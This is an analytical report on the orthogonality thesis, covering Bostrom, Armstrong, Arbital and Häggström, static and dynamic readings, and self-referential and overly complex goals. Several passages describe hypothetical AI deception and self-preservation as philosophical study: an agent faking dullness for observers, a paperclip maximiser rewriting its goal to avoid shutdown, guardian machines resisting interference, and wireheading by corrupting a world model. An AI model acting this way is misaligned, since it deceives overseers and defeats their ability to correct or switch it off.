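# Counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis and the version that survives them

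## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what would refute it?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals are independent in principle, so that a very capable mind could pursue almost anything, including things people would find pointless or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. It has since served as a premise in many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity, because it implies that a machine much cleverer than its makers need not come to want what is good simply by being clever.

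Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. He then wrote that almost any degree of intelligence could "in principle" be combined with "more or less any final goal". Most later disputes concern the hedges in that sentence. "More or less" allows an unspecified number of exceptions, and "in principle" leaves open whether anyone could ever build such an agent.

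### Goals and intelligence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of chess, where capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal and checkmate is the final goal. John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, found no definition of "final goal" in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, so he defined final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does.

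That definition suits a machine whose programmers have written down its objective. For less clear-cut cases, Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers a behavioural test, under which an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a system that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. The test is rough, because it would also be passed by a trader who makes ice cream everywhere only as a means of making money.

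By intelligence Bostrom means instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition includes no standard for judging the ends. He illustrates it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his strange preference and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Danaher compares this to the way economists talk about rationality, in which someone whose great desire is to count blades of grass is as rational as anyone else, provided he pursues it consistently. Whether "intelligence" ought to cover more than this is a separate dispute. Bostrom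 uses the narrow definition for a practical reason, which is that a system that fails some philosopher's standard of reasonableness may still be very powerful, and one needs to know how skilled it is to predict its effects.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces it to a paper Bostrom wrote in 2003. Such an AI could have broad knowledge and need not act obsessively from day to day, because it would study physics, acquire money and be pleasant to its makers as long as each of these raised the expected number of paperclips. Bostrom also imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to keep calculating digits of pi.

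### The exceptions Bostrom built in

Bostrom attached three caveats to the thesis from the start. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motives. A set of motives may count as an agent's own only if it is integrated with the agent's decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And an intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it has an urgent desire to be stupid. He called these "weak constraints" and asked readers not to let them obscure the main idea.

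The writer Lincoln Cannon objected within the month, in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012). He was unsure what the caveat about integration meant, but the other two seemed strong to him. He argued that, for any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex. He also thought the example of the mind that wants to be stupid was far too narrow, because innumerable purposes undermine the agent pursuing them, by changing either the agent or its surroundings, and so prevent it from carrying on as it is. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), he noted that *Superintelligence* had dropped the word "weak", but he still objected to the book's conclusion because he thought large swaths of possible goals remained incompatible with large swaths of possible intelligence.

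Cannon is right about the number of exceptions, but that number is a poor measure of how much they weaken the thesis. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million, yet it is still sensible to say that more or less any whole number is not divisible by a million. The strength of the thesis depends on which goals the exceptions rule out. The memory constraint mainly rules out goals for simple agents, while the arguments about dangerous AI concern very capable agents with goals as easy to state as "more paperclips". The point about self-undermining goals is a stronger objection, because it is less obvious how many goals are self-undermining.

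### A claim that something exists

The orthogonality thesis claims that for more or less every goal *g* and every level of intelligence *i*, there is a possible agent with both. A single pair (*g*, *i*) that no possible agent could combine would refute the version without "more or less".

So a single unusual agent can't refute the thesis. If an AI company built a system that grew kinder with every gain in ability, that would be evidence about that system, or about that way of building systems, but it would leave open whether some other design could be equally able and indifferent to everyone. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes the same point about whole families of designs. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent with an exact mathematical specification, can care only about direct functions of its sensory input, such as a reward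 signal, and couldn't easily be reworked to care about the number of diamonds in the world. This limit doesn't refute the thesis, because the thesis is about the whole space of possible designs.

Existence claims can also look easier to support than they are. The Arbital article argues that if a million bits describe a mind, then "some mind has property P" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. It concedes that this works for any property, including believing that 2 + 2 = 5. One commenter there compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. A large space of possible minds shifts the burden of proof a little, but settling the matter takes an example of such a mind or a method for constructing one. Armstrong points to a method for the idealised case. AIXI, the uncomputable model on which AIXI-tl is based, is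 the best possible maximiser of any reward signal it is given, so in theory a superbly intelligent agent could pursue any goal that can be measured and turned into a reward.

One impossible pairing of intelligence and goal, however, is enough to refute the literal version, and such pairings exist. Armstrong, who wrote the longest defence of the thesis, opens by calling it false when "taken literally", and defends a restricted version that excludes goals complex enough to cripple the agent and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The open question is how many exceptions "more or less" can cover before the claim becomes empty. As the commenter who brought up prime factorisations under the Arbital article saw, if "goal" ends up meaning whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is true by definition. A defender therefore has to name the exceptions in advance and justify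 them on grounds other than that they are inconvenient.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives a useful standard for counterexamples to the thesis. The objector must show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having, or for learning, certain problem-solving abilities. An example of a strange goal is not enough. How hard this is to show depends on which reading of the thesis the objector is challenging.

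### Static and dynamic readings

On the static reading of the thesis, an agent with a given goal and a given level of intelligence can exist at some moment, whatever happened before and whatever comes next. The dynamic reading also requires that the agent be able to come about, and to keep both its goal and its intelligence over time.

Armstrong chooses the static reading, which treats the thesis as a claim about possible states. He declines to argue that goals and intelligence can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", partly because such a claim would be hard even to define. The difference matters for a mind that wants to be less intelligent. Armstrong grants that one could make a case for such an agent at any level of intelligence, for an instant. But it will not stay at that level, and it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent in the first place. These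 two obstacles are separate, and a goal might face only one of them.

A counterexample to the static reading must show that an agent could not have a particular combination of intelligence and goal even for a moment, for example because the goal contradicts itself or because there is a physical limit on what a mind can store. A counterexample to the dynamic reading only has to show that no agent could come to have the combination, or that any agent that had it would lose it. The dynamic reading is therefore easier to refute, and it is also more relevant to anyone worried about real machines, which have histories and keep running. A case of an agent changing its goal counts against the dynamic reading only if every agent with that goal and that intelligence would have to change, whatever its design.

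### Weak and strong forms

The Arbital article instead distinguishes whether an agent is possible from what drawbacks it must have. In its weak form, the thesis is that for any tractable goal, such as making paperclips, some possible agent pursues that goal with high intelligence. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, need not have a blind spot about itself, and faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

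"Tractable" excludes some goals. No amount of intelligence helps an agent that wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. Nor could anybody make progress on making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. Arbital also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve, such as "make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips".

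The article tests the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens offer to pay a fortune for every paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would yield, search for a plan that yields a lot, and remember to eat in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at this as an equally able agent doing it for the money. The strong form would be false if the agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could keep going only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this failure made it worse at thinking in general. The paid agent would not have this handicap, so it could grow much more intelligent.

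Defenders of the strong form cannot count that handicap as part of the goal's difficulty, because Arbital's measure of tractability covers only the search for actions in the outside world. If an agent had special trouble making sure it would keep wanting its goal, and had this trouble with every goal except kindness to all thinking beings, that would count against the thesis.

Jessica Taylor, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, restates the strong form in terms of the length of a program:

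complexity(agent) ≈ complexity(intelligence) + complexity(goal) + a constant

A counterexample would be a goal that takes extra machinery to combine with a given level of intelligence, beyond what the goal and the intelligence each require. An objector only has to show that an agent with this goal would always need more machinery than its rivals, not that the agent is impossible.

Even sympathetic readers disagree about how large a loss of efficiency would refute the thesis. In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and have about the same level of technology. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the shortfall approaches zero as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence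 was far too high even if the bar dropped to 50% efficiency. He also thought a small shortfall wouldn't matter much. In his toy model, two projects race to dominate the world, and luck spreads their productivity by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. On those figures, refuting the strictest version of the strong form would change almost nothing about the practical outlook. The model is very simple, though, and Christiano noted that the disadvantage grows if there are more competitors or if the race lasts long enough for luck to average out.

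Miller and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" differently. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal and any level of intelligence are compatible in every environment. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any goal and level of intelligence, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. They describe a paperclip maximiser that rewrites its own goal to include human welfare because its programmers would otherwise switch it off. They count this against their strong thesis but not their weak one. In this report's terms, the example concerns the dynamic reading, because the agent already exists when its circumstances give it a reason to become an agent with a different goal. From here on, this report uses "weak" and "strong" in the Arbital sense.

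### Possible, buildable, likely

Bostrom warned in a footnote that his thesis concerned logical possibility. It does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build one. Armstrong distinguishes agents that can exist in theory from agents that humans could build. He admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents humans could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He defends a weaker claim about these agents, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their possible final goals.

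To show that a capable agent could not have a particular goal even in theory, an objector must show that such an agent would involve a contradiction or violate a law of nature. To show that people could not build one in practice, the objector must show that every method within human reach would fail. This is a claim about engineering, and a new method could overturn it. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper (2022) imagines that the only workable routes to advanced AI are copying human brains or re-running evolution. Many alien goals would then be possible in theory but out of reach, at least for a time.

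The orthogonality thesis, as stated, does not cover how likely an advanced AI is to have any particular goal. If nearly every developer wants a system that gets on with people, and such a system is no harder to make than any other kind, then nearly every advanced AI might turn out friendly, but a paperclip maximiser would still be possible. Dung accepts this consequence. Strictly speaking, the thesis is compatible with the conclusion that a superintelligence would very likely be moral, although that conclusion goes against the spirit in which people usually invoke the thesis.

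Cooper complains that people defend the modest claim, that a hostile superintelligence is possible, and then carry on as though they had established that one is probable, or even that we can infer nothing about motives from intelligence. The name may be partly to blame, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll Cooper ran, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Because the polls had so few respondents and the answers changed with the wording, they are better evidence that confusion exists than of how common it is. Cooper's logical objection doesn't depend on the polls, since we can infer very little about how often something will exist from a proof that it can.

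Evidence that intelligent systems tend to have decent goals does not refute the orthogonality thesis, but it may weaken an argument that relies on a stronger claim. Tarsney reads the thesis modestly, as roughly the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals.

### Two ways to deny it

Armstrong distinguishes two positions that opponents might hold about the superintelligences humans could design. Incompleteness is the view that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. Convergence is the view that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range of motives humans already have. Convergence entails incompleteness, and incompleteness alone contradicts the thesis. Most people who reject the thesis have convergence in mind, usually on morality.

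The two need very different amounts of evidence. Armstrong argues that a believer in convergence must hold that, for the vast majority of goals, a being with the goal could build a superintelligence but could never build one that shared the goal, even if it knew about the pull towards convergence and did everything it could to resist. He finds that very hard to believe. He also asks why being unable to instil a goal would make goals converge, since failed attempts might instead scatter the results more widely. His argument assumes that a superintelligence with the goal can exist, which some opponents would not accept. And as Cooper points out, it counts only against the view that convergence is inevitable, because goals could still cluster heavily, as human goals do, without any law forcing them to.

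The same argument is weaker against incompleteness, as Armstrong says, because it is quite plausible that some kinds of goal are possible in theory but that nobody could instil them. Incompleteness also does not guarantee that the missing goals are the bad ones. The Arbital article reports, with a caveat about quoting him correctly, that Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some tractable goals can remain stable in a powerful AI. If developers can reliably train a system only on what its sensors register, for instance, the missing goals might include the human-friendly ones, which would refute the thesis and make AI more dangerous.

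## Can an intelligent agent want to be stupid or ignorant?

Self-referential goals, which mention the agent that holds them, are the most obvious counterexamples to the literal thesis. Armstrong's examples are an agent that wants to be much less efficient, one that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient, and one that wants to prove the Gödel statement of "the being I would be if I were more intelligent". In an earlier draft, he phrased the first goal as "I want to be an idiot!" He uses "efficient" to mean intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

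Such goals cause trouble in three ways. An agent may hold a goal but destroy its own intelligence in pursuing it. It may hold a goal that no agent at its level of intelligence can achieve. Or it may have a goal that it can achieve only if it doesn't know something, perhaps even that it has the goal.

### Wanting to be stupid

An agent with a goal usually wants something that isn't yet true. A paperclip maximiser can exist in a world without paperclips. Likewise, a brilliant planner can, without contradiction, have low ability as its only final goal, although it can't have achieved that goal while it is still brilliant.

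The Arbital article's test, in which aliens pay for paperclips, has the same result when adapted to this case. Suppose the aliens paid a fortune for every year in which a person's mind stayed dull. A clever person would have no special trouble thinking of drugs or surgery, comparing how well they would work, and hiring someone to see the plan through. If a clever mind can plan for stupidity as a means, it is hard to see why another couldn't plan for it as an end. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that defenders really need an "Upscalability thesis", which says that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. The wish to be stupid meets this condition too when the agent is considered at a single moment, so the static reading survives.

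People who avoid learning are mostly evidence that ordinary final goals can give someone a reason to be less able. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines the claim that advanced AIs would naturally try to improve themselves, mentions people who give up cognitive ability for other pleasures. It also cites the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that the more learned and witty people were, the fitter they would be to act for Satan. For Cotton, avoiding learning was a way to stay out of Satan's service. A reply to the paper calls this sort of teaching a "defensive tactic". Neither example requires anyone to want a dull mind for its own sake.

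The wish to be stupid does cause trouble over time, but how soon depends on what exactly the agent wants. If "less efficient" means below some fixed level, the agent can stop when it gets there. If it means less efficient than the agent is at each moment, the agent keeps declining until it can no longer act on the wish. The period the agent cares about matters even more. An agent that cares only about being stupid today will act today, but one that wants to be stupid for centuries has a reason to stay intelligent for a while, because intelligence helps it arrange that future.

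An invented example shows how large this effect can be. An agent values each of the next 1,000 years in which its ability stays low, and it values nothing else. If it dulls itself today, it can no longer defend its condition, and each year there is a 1% chance that somebody restores its ability for good. That gives it about 100 dull years on average. Alternatively, it can spend ten years building a guardian, a machine whose goal is to keep the agent dull, and dull itself afterwards. Suppose the guardian has a 10 in 11 chance of working for all the remaining 990 years and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected number of dull years is then

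990 × 10/11 = 900.

The agent does nine times as well by staying clever for ten years. With an equally reliable guardian, it would still benefit from any delay shorter than 890 years, since (1,000 − 890) × 10/11 = 100. It also has reason to be thorough, because an eleventh year of work is worthwhile if it raises the guardian's chance of working by a tenth of a percentage point.

This agent eventually loses its intelligence, so it is still an exception to the dynamic reading. But in year five it would be a capable planner that gathers resources and resists interference, and in year 500 a capable guardian machine would probably still be working on the same project. The guardian's goal concerns another agent's mind, so it gives the guardian no reason to become stupid itself.

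The example also weakens Armstrong's doubt about how an agent that wants to be stupid could have become intelligent. A moderately dull agent that expects others to raise its ability, and can't yet build a guardian, has a reason to make itself cleverer first. Somebody else could also build the agent to be clever. The doubt remains for an agent that is too dull to reason this way and has no such builder.

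Miller and colleagues list a superintelligence that wants to be stupid as an exception even to the modest claim that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in some environment. That seems too strong. Bostrom raised the example only for minds that can modify themselves. If the agent's keepers gave it no access to its own code or hardware, and nobody else would make it stupid, it could stay superintelligent and never achieve its goal.

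### Pleasing an audience

The agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient needs only their good opinion. If they judge it by its behaviour, it can pretend to be dull, and its intelligence will usually help it pretend convincingly. It would have to become dull only if they could inspect its mind. Miller and colleagues set a similar condition for agents that rewrite their goals to influence others, who must be able to observe those goals at least partly. The wish to impress therefore leads to stupidity only in some circumstances and only over time, so it does not count against the static reading.

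Such goals are also hard to recognise from their wording. Suppose an agent wants to impress its maker, Anna. That goal doesn't mention intelligence, but if Anna wants a less intelligent machine and can test its intelligence, the agent has a reason to become less intelligent. If she later changes her mind, the same goal gives it a reason to become more intelligent.

### The Gödel statement

The remaining example draws on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if the rules never yield both a statement and its negation. Gödel considered systems that are strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. He assigned a number to every formula and proof, so a claim about proofs, such as "system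 S contains a proof of this formula", became a claim about numbers, which one can write in S itself. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when S contains no proof of G.

Suppose S contained a proof of G. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, so S could also prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the negation of G. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, which means that G is true. A stronger system can prove G. Adding the axiom that S is consistent is enough, because this argument can then be repeated inside the new system. But if the new system is also consistent, it has its own Gödel statement that it cannot prove, and the same goes for every further extension.

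To apply this to minds, suppose an agent at each level of intelligence can prove exactly the theorems of some consistent system. Suppose also that each level's system proves everything the lower levels prove, plus the Gödel statement of the level just below. An agent at level 5 wants to prove the Gödel statement for level 6. It can't, because even an agent at level 6 can't, and an agent at level 5 can prove less.

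Whether the agent can succeed by improving itself depends on how we read its goal. If the target stays fixed, the agent can prove the level 6 statement once it reaches level 7, so it can succeed by becoming more intelligent. If "the being I would be if I were more intelligent" always means one level above the agent's current level, then at level 7 it wants to prove the level 8 statement, and it will never achieve its goal.

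These levels are artificial. A computer that runs the same proof search ten times faster is better at getting things done, but its axioms, and therefore its Gödel statement, stay the same. And adding an axiom doesn't take much intelligence. Even if we accept the levels, the example is hard to reconcile with something else Armstrong says.

In a footnote to his restricted thesis, Armstrong accepts that agents can have logically impossible goals. He thinks an intelligence could perfectly well have the goal of disproving modus ponens within classical logic. Modus ponens is the rule that lets one infer B from A together with "if A then B". The agent would quickly realise that its goal amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. If an agent can want that, an agent at level 5 can want to prove the level 6 statement. It will fail, but the thesis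 is about which goals agents can have, whether or not they achieve them. So the Gödel goal is not an exception to the thesis on the static reading, which Armstrong chose.

He could rescue the example with his behavioural test, which identifies an agent's goals from the outcomes it actually brings about. No agent ever disproves modus ponens, and no agent at level 5 ever proves the level 6 statement, so the test rules out both goals for these agents. But then the footnote is wrong. Both goals are possible if having a goal means trying to achieve it, but neither is if it means reliably achieving it.

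The remaining oddity is that, if the target moves, the agent can't become more intelligent and still want the same proof, because each improvement changes which proof it wants. That fits Armstrong's description of the goal as mathematically incompatible with "changes in intelligence", but he doesn't defend any claim about changes. The instability is also mild, because the agent is like someone who always wants the newest phone, whose wish stays the same as new phones come out.

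In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examines four lines of criticism of the orthogonality thesis and of Bostrom's companion thesis, that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones. One of the four concerns self-referential contradictions. According to Miller and colleagues, Häggström elaborates on the superintelligence that wants to be stupid and gives other examples. He judges all four lines "far from conclusive" and treats them as grounds for caution and for further work on the scope of the two theses. A single contradiction would disprove a mathematical theorem, but Häggström says in his introduction that neither thesis has a theorem's precision.

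The interview *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019) treats self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate problems. Wanting to be stupid is self-referential but coherent, while wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd is incoherent but not self-referential. A goal can also be both. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to fail at every final goal it has. It would then succeed exactly when it failed. This goal is worse than that of disproving modus ponens, because an agent seeking a disproof at least knows what one would look like and can search for it. An agent that aims only to fail has no reason to count any plan as better than another, so we may doubt that it has a goal at all.

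### Wanting not to know

Not knowing a single fact does little to make an agent less capable. A doctor may prefer never to learn whether she carries the gene for an incurable disease, and she can still be brilliant at medicine. Similarly, an AI whose final goal is never to learn the millionth digit of pi could still be very good at everything else.

But ignorance gets harder to keep as intelligence rises, because a better reasoner can infer the unwanted fact from less evidence. The doctor, for example, may recognise the first symptoms in herself. An agent that wants not to know something must stay away from the evidence, which requires some idea of where the evidence is. It could build a filter, a separate machine that knows the fact and hides whatever would reveal it to the agent. But if the unwanted knowledge is connected to nearly everything, the filter has to hide nearly everything. An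 agent that avoids knowing any physics, for instance, will be a poor engineer. Over time, a goal of this kind caps the agent's intelligence at a level that depends on how much knowledge the agent wants to avoid.

Suppose an agent's final goal is not to know what its final goal is. A highly intelligent agent could have this goal and, at a given moment, be fully aware of it. The goal would then be unachieved, and the agent would try to forget it. Afterwards the agent might still have the goal, in the sense that something in its machinery steered it away from finding out, much as a person may unknowingly change the subject whenever a certain topic comes up.

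Whether the agent could stay highly intelligent while remaining ignorant depends on how much self-knowledge intelligence requires. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any. People still plan well enough to put satellites into orbit. An agent that needed to predict its own behaviour accurately would find ignorance harder to maintain, because it would notice itself avoiding the subject and might work out why. To stay ignorant, it would need a blind spot about itself, but according to the strong form of the thesis, no agent needs one. A defender can reply that the agent wanted the blind spot, so it is part of the difficulty of the goal itself.

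The static reading survives these cases, because in each one the agent can at least briefly want the ignorance that it lacks. A counterexample would have to make ignorance a condition of having the goal. One such goal is defined so that an agent has it only while it doesn't know that it has it. If a level of intelligence is defined to include complete knowledge of one's own goals, no agent at that level could have this goal, even for an instant.

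That pair would refute the thesis if the words "more or less" were removed, but it barely weakens the thesis as worded. The goal is defined partly by how the agent must think, and the Arbital article already excludes such goals. The contradiction also disappears if intelligence means only skill at prediction and planning, since a chess program can search for checkmate without representing itself as having a goal.

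### Does every goal about the world refer to the agent?

The exceptions so far are few and strange, but the pseudonymous writer lsusr argues in *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* that they are much more common than Armstrong supposed. In lsusr's view, the thesis applies fully to an AI trained on a closed world such as chess or Minecraft. But an AI that acts on the physical world is part of that world and, if it is powerful, an important part, so its picture of the world must include itself. lsusr concludes that every powerful AI with goals about the physical world is an exception to the thesis.

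The post supports this by sketching such an AI with three parts: a world model that predicts what will happen, a value function that ranks possible states of the world, and a search function that uses both to choose actions. lsusr treats the world model and the search function as two optimisers with different objectives, since the model adjusts itself to reduce its prediction errors while the search function seeks actions that lead to highly ranked states. If the search function is much more capable than the world model, it may corrupt the model so that it indicates success, because that is the easiest route to a high ranking. This is wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success instead of achieving what the measure was for. If the world model is much more capable, it can give the search function false predictions that lead to actions which make those predictions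 come true.

lsusr's remedy for wireheading is to write "don't break the world model" into the value function. Any powerful AI that acts on the world would need this clause, so lsusr counts it as a general limit on goals. In the discussion below the post, lsusr clarified that the limit falls on which values are viable once an agent's intelligence is high enough, and not on how intelligent an agent can be.

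Several replies denied that needing an accurate model means needing a different final goal. One commenter pointed out that an agent with a difficult goal has a reason to understand whatever affects its chances of success, so an accurate model can be an instrumental goal. The commenter conceded that the agent must start with a model good enough for it to recognize this.

Another reply distinguished between two goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible *according to its counting machinery* may tamper with the machinery once it is clever enough, since this achieves exactly what it wants. An AI that wants real paperclips will use its present, undamaged model to assess the plan to tamper, and will reject the plan because it leads to very few paperclips. Its goal therefore already gives it a reason to protect the model.

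The idea of a deceptive world model also drew criticism. To mislead the search function usefully, the model would have to be a whole agent inside the agent, with an accurate picture of the world kept apart from the false one and a way to choose among false pictures by their effects. One commenter objected that this design wastes computing power, giving the example of a model that invents a horde of zombies on the left to scare the search function into going right, while keeping track of the fact that there are none. Someone else observed that the AI models then in the news had no identifiable world model and goal-seeker whose intelligence one could compare.

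Another commenter asked whether the agent could avoid the problem by building a separate optimiser, much as the agent that wants to be dull builds a guardian. lsusr answered that the circularity would remain, because the builder and the machine would refer to each other. The commenter agreed that anything acting on a world it belongs to involves some circularity, but did not think this limited intelligence.

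The replies are more convincing. An agent can be part of the world without its goal being about itself. A paperclip maximiser might finally melt down its own hardware to make the last few paperclips, but until then it would protect its mind because its mind is useful, and its goal would be only about paperclips throughout. Even if lsusr were right, the limit on the orthogonality thesis would be slight, because any goal that leads an agent to corrupt its model has a close variant that adds an instruction to leave the model alone. The post is more convincing about the dynamic reading, since an agent that doesn't distinguish reported success from real success may soon stop acting on the outside world.

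### Is it fair to exclude these goals?

Armstrong deals with his examples by excluding goals that "intrinsically refer" to the agent's level of intelligence. He has a good reason to exclude them, because the thesis is that intelligence and goals vary independently, and a goal that refers to the agent's intelligence ties the two together by definition. The exclusion is also easy to apply in advance, since it depends on the content of a goal and not on whether the goal turns out to be a counterexample. The thesis still covers the goals that people worry about, such as making paperclips.

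Excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence doesn't solve the problem well, though. On Armstrong's static reading, the exclusion is mostly unnecessary, since a clever agent can want to be duller, at least briefly. It rules out some harmless goals, such as wanting to be as intelligent as possible, and allows some that cause trouble over time, such as wanting to know no physics, which refers to the agent's knowledge rather than its intelligence.

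A more exact rule for the dynamic reading would exclude every goal that an agent can achieve only by giving up ability, however the goal is worded. But to apply that rule, one must first work out how the agent would achieve the goal. A critic could fairly object that excluding goals that require an agent to give up intelligence is close to excluding goals that are incompatible with intelligence, and excluding the latter would make the thesis true by definition.

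Threats and rewards from other agents raise a further difficulty. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger AI that can read its code and wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger AI orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it obeys.

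If the captor instead orders the paperclip maximiser to make itself stupid, the maximiser has the same reason to obey. Its goal refers only to paperclips, so Armstrong's exclusion doesn't apply. In his draft, Armstrong remarked that a gun to the head changes what people do without changing their intelligence. That is true of most threats, but not of a threat that demands stupidity. Miller and colleagues explain why almost any agent would benefit from becoming rational, but they make exceptions for an agent whose final goal partly involves being irrational and for an agent that others would treat worse if they knew it was rational. Armstrong's exclusion covers only the first exception, because it concerns only what the agent itself wants.

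Whether a rational agent would give in is disputed. Häggström notes that his ultimatum works on an agent that follows causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected effects. It also works under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach in which an agent treats its choice as also determining what copies of its decision procedure do and what others predict it will do. If others can predict that an agent will refuse such demands, they have less reason to make them. But the ultimatum also contains an offer, and a policy of resisting threats gives the agent no reason to refuse a good offer. If 10^17 paperclips is more than the agent could ever make by itself, it may agree to become stupid in exchange for them.

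Armstrong doesn't need to widen his exclusion to cover this case. The agent is both brilliant and devoted to paperclips when the ultimatum arrives, so the case doesn't refute the static reading. The dynamic reading needs a condition about the agent's surroundings, because no agent, whatever its goal, can count on staying intelligent in a world where someone stronger punishes intelligence. An agent that wanted postage stamps or human happiness would face the same pressure to become stupid, provided its captor could threaten or offer enough of what it wanted.

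## Can a goal be too complicated for any agent to hold?

Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to consult each time it checks what it wants. He is right that an agent with either goal could not function intelligently on any reasonable scale, but the two agents fail for different reasons. An agent may lack the room to store a goal, the means to check whether an outcome meets it, a way to find actions that serve it, or the concepts to represent it.

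### Storing, checking and acting

The five-planet goal is mainly a storage problem. The twenty-year goal might need hardly any storage, since a short rule can take a very long time to apply. If the agent had to consult it once for each of a thousand plans, comparing them would take 20,000 years. But a mind that ran a thousand times faster would need only about a week per consultation, so the goal might slow it down without making it unable to act.

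An agent can also want something it can't check. Suppose it wants a sign to show the last digit of the 10^100th prime. The goal takes one line to write down, and painting a digit is easy, but no known method would find that prime on any computer people could realistically build. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the agent can paint one of those and have about a one in four chance of being right. It has the goal and acts on it sensibly, although it will never learn whether it succeeded.

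The goal of making a hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero is harder. A hash function turns any data into a random-looking number of fixed length, and the slightest change in the data produces a completely different number. Arbital's example uses SHA-512, whose output is 512 bits long, so a random input would give zero about once in 10^154 tries. The function is a short program, which makes the goal easy to store. Checking it would take a digital record of the whole universe, including the agent. Even if somebody told the agent the hash at every moment, it wouldn't know what to do, because no action predictably brings the hash closer to zero.

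An agent can easily store the goal of having a number of apples that is both even and odd. It can also easily check whether the goal is met by counting the apples, and the answer is always no. The agent lacks only an action that would achieve the goal.

Arbital's thesis therefore doesn't cover the apple goal, because it excludes any goal that nobody could make progress on. Armstrong's thesis excludes only goals that are too complex to use, so it still covers the apple goal.

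### Counting the goals that fit

A small calculation shows how many goals the storage limit excludes. Suppose an agent describes the world by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain factory is running. That gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible states. Suppose also that its goal ranks all of these from best to worst, without ties. *N* states have *N*! possible rankings (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1), and singling out an arbitrary one takes log₂(*N*!) bits:

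log₂(1,048,576!) ≈ 19.5 million bits ≈ 2.4 megabytes.

That is about the size of a photograph on a phone. But with 300 features, there are about 2 × 10^90 states, and an arbitrary ranking of them takes about 6 × 10^92 bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even at one bit per atom it is too small by a factor of six trillion. At the same density, five planets the size of Earth could hold an arbitrary ranking over 161 features but not 162.

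Simpler goals don't help much. An agent that only sorts states into acceptable and unacceptable still needs one bit for each state, which comes to 2 × 10^90 bits for 300 features.

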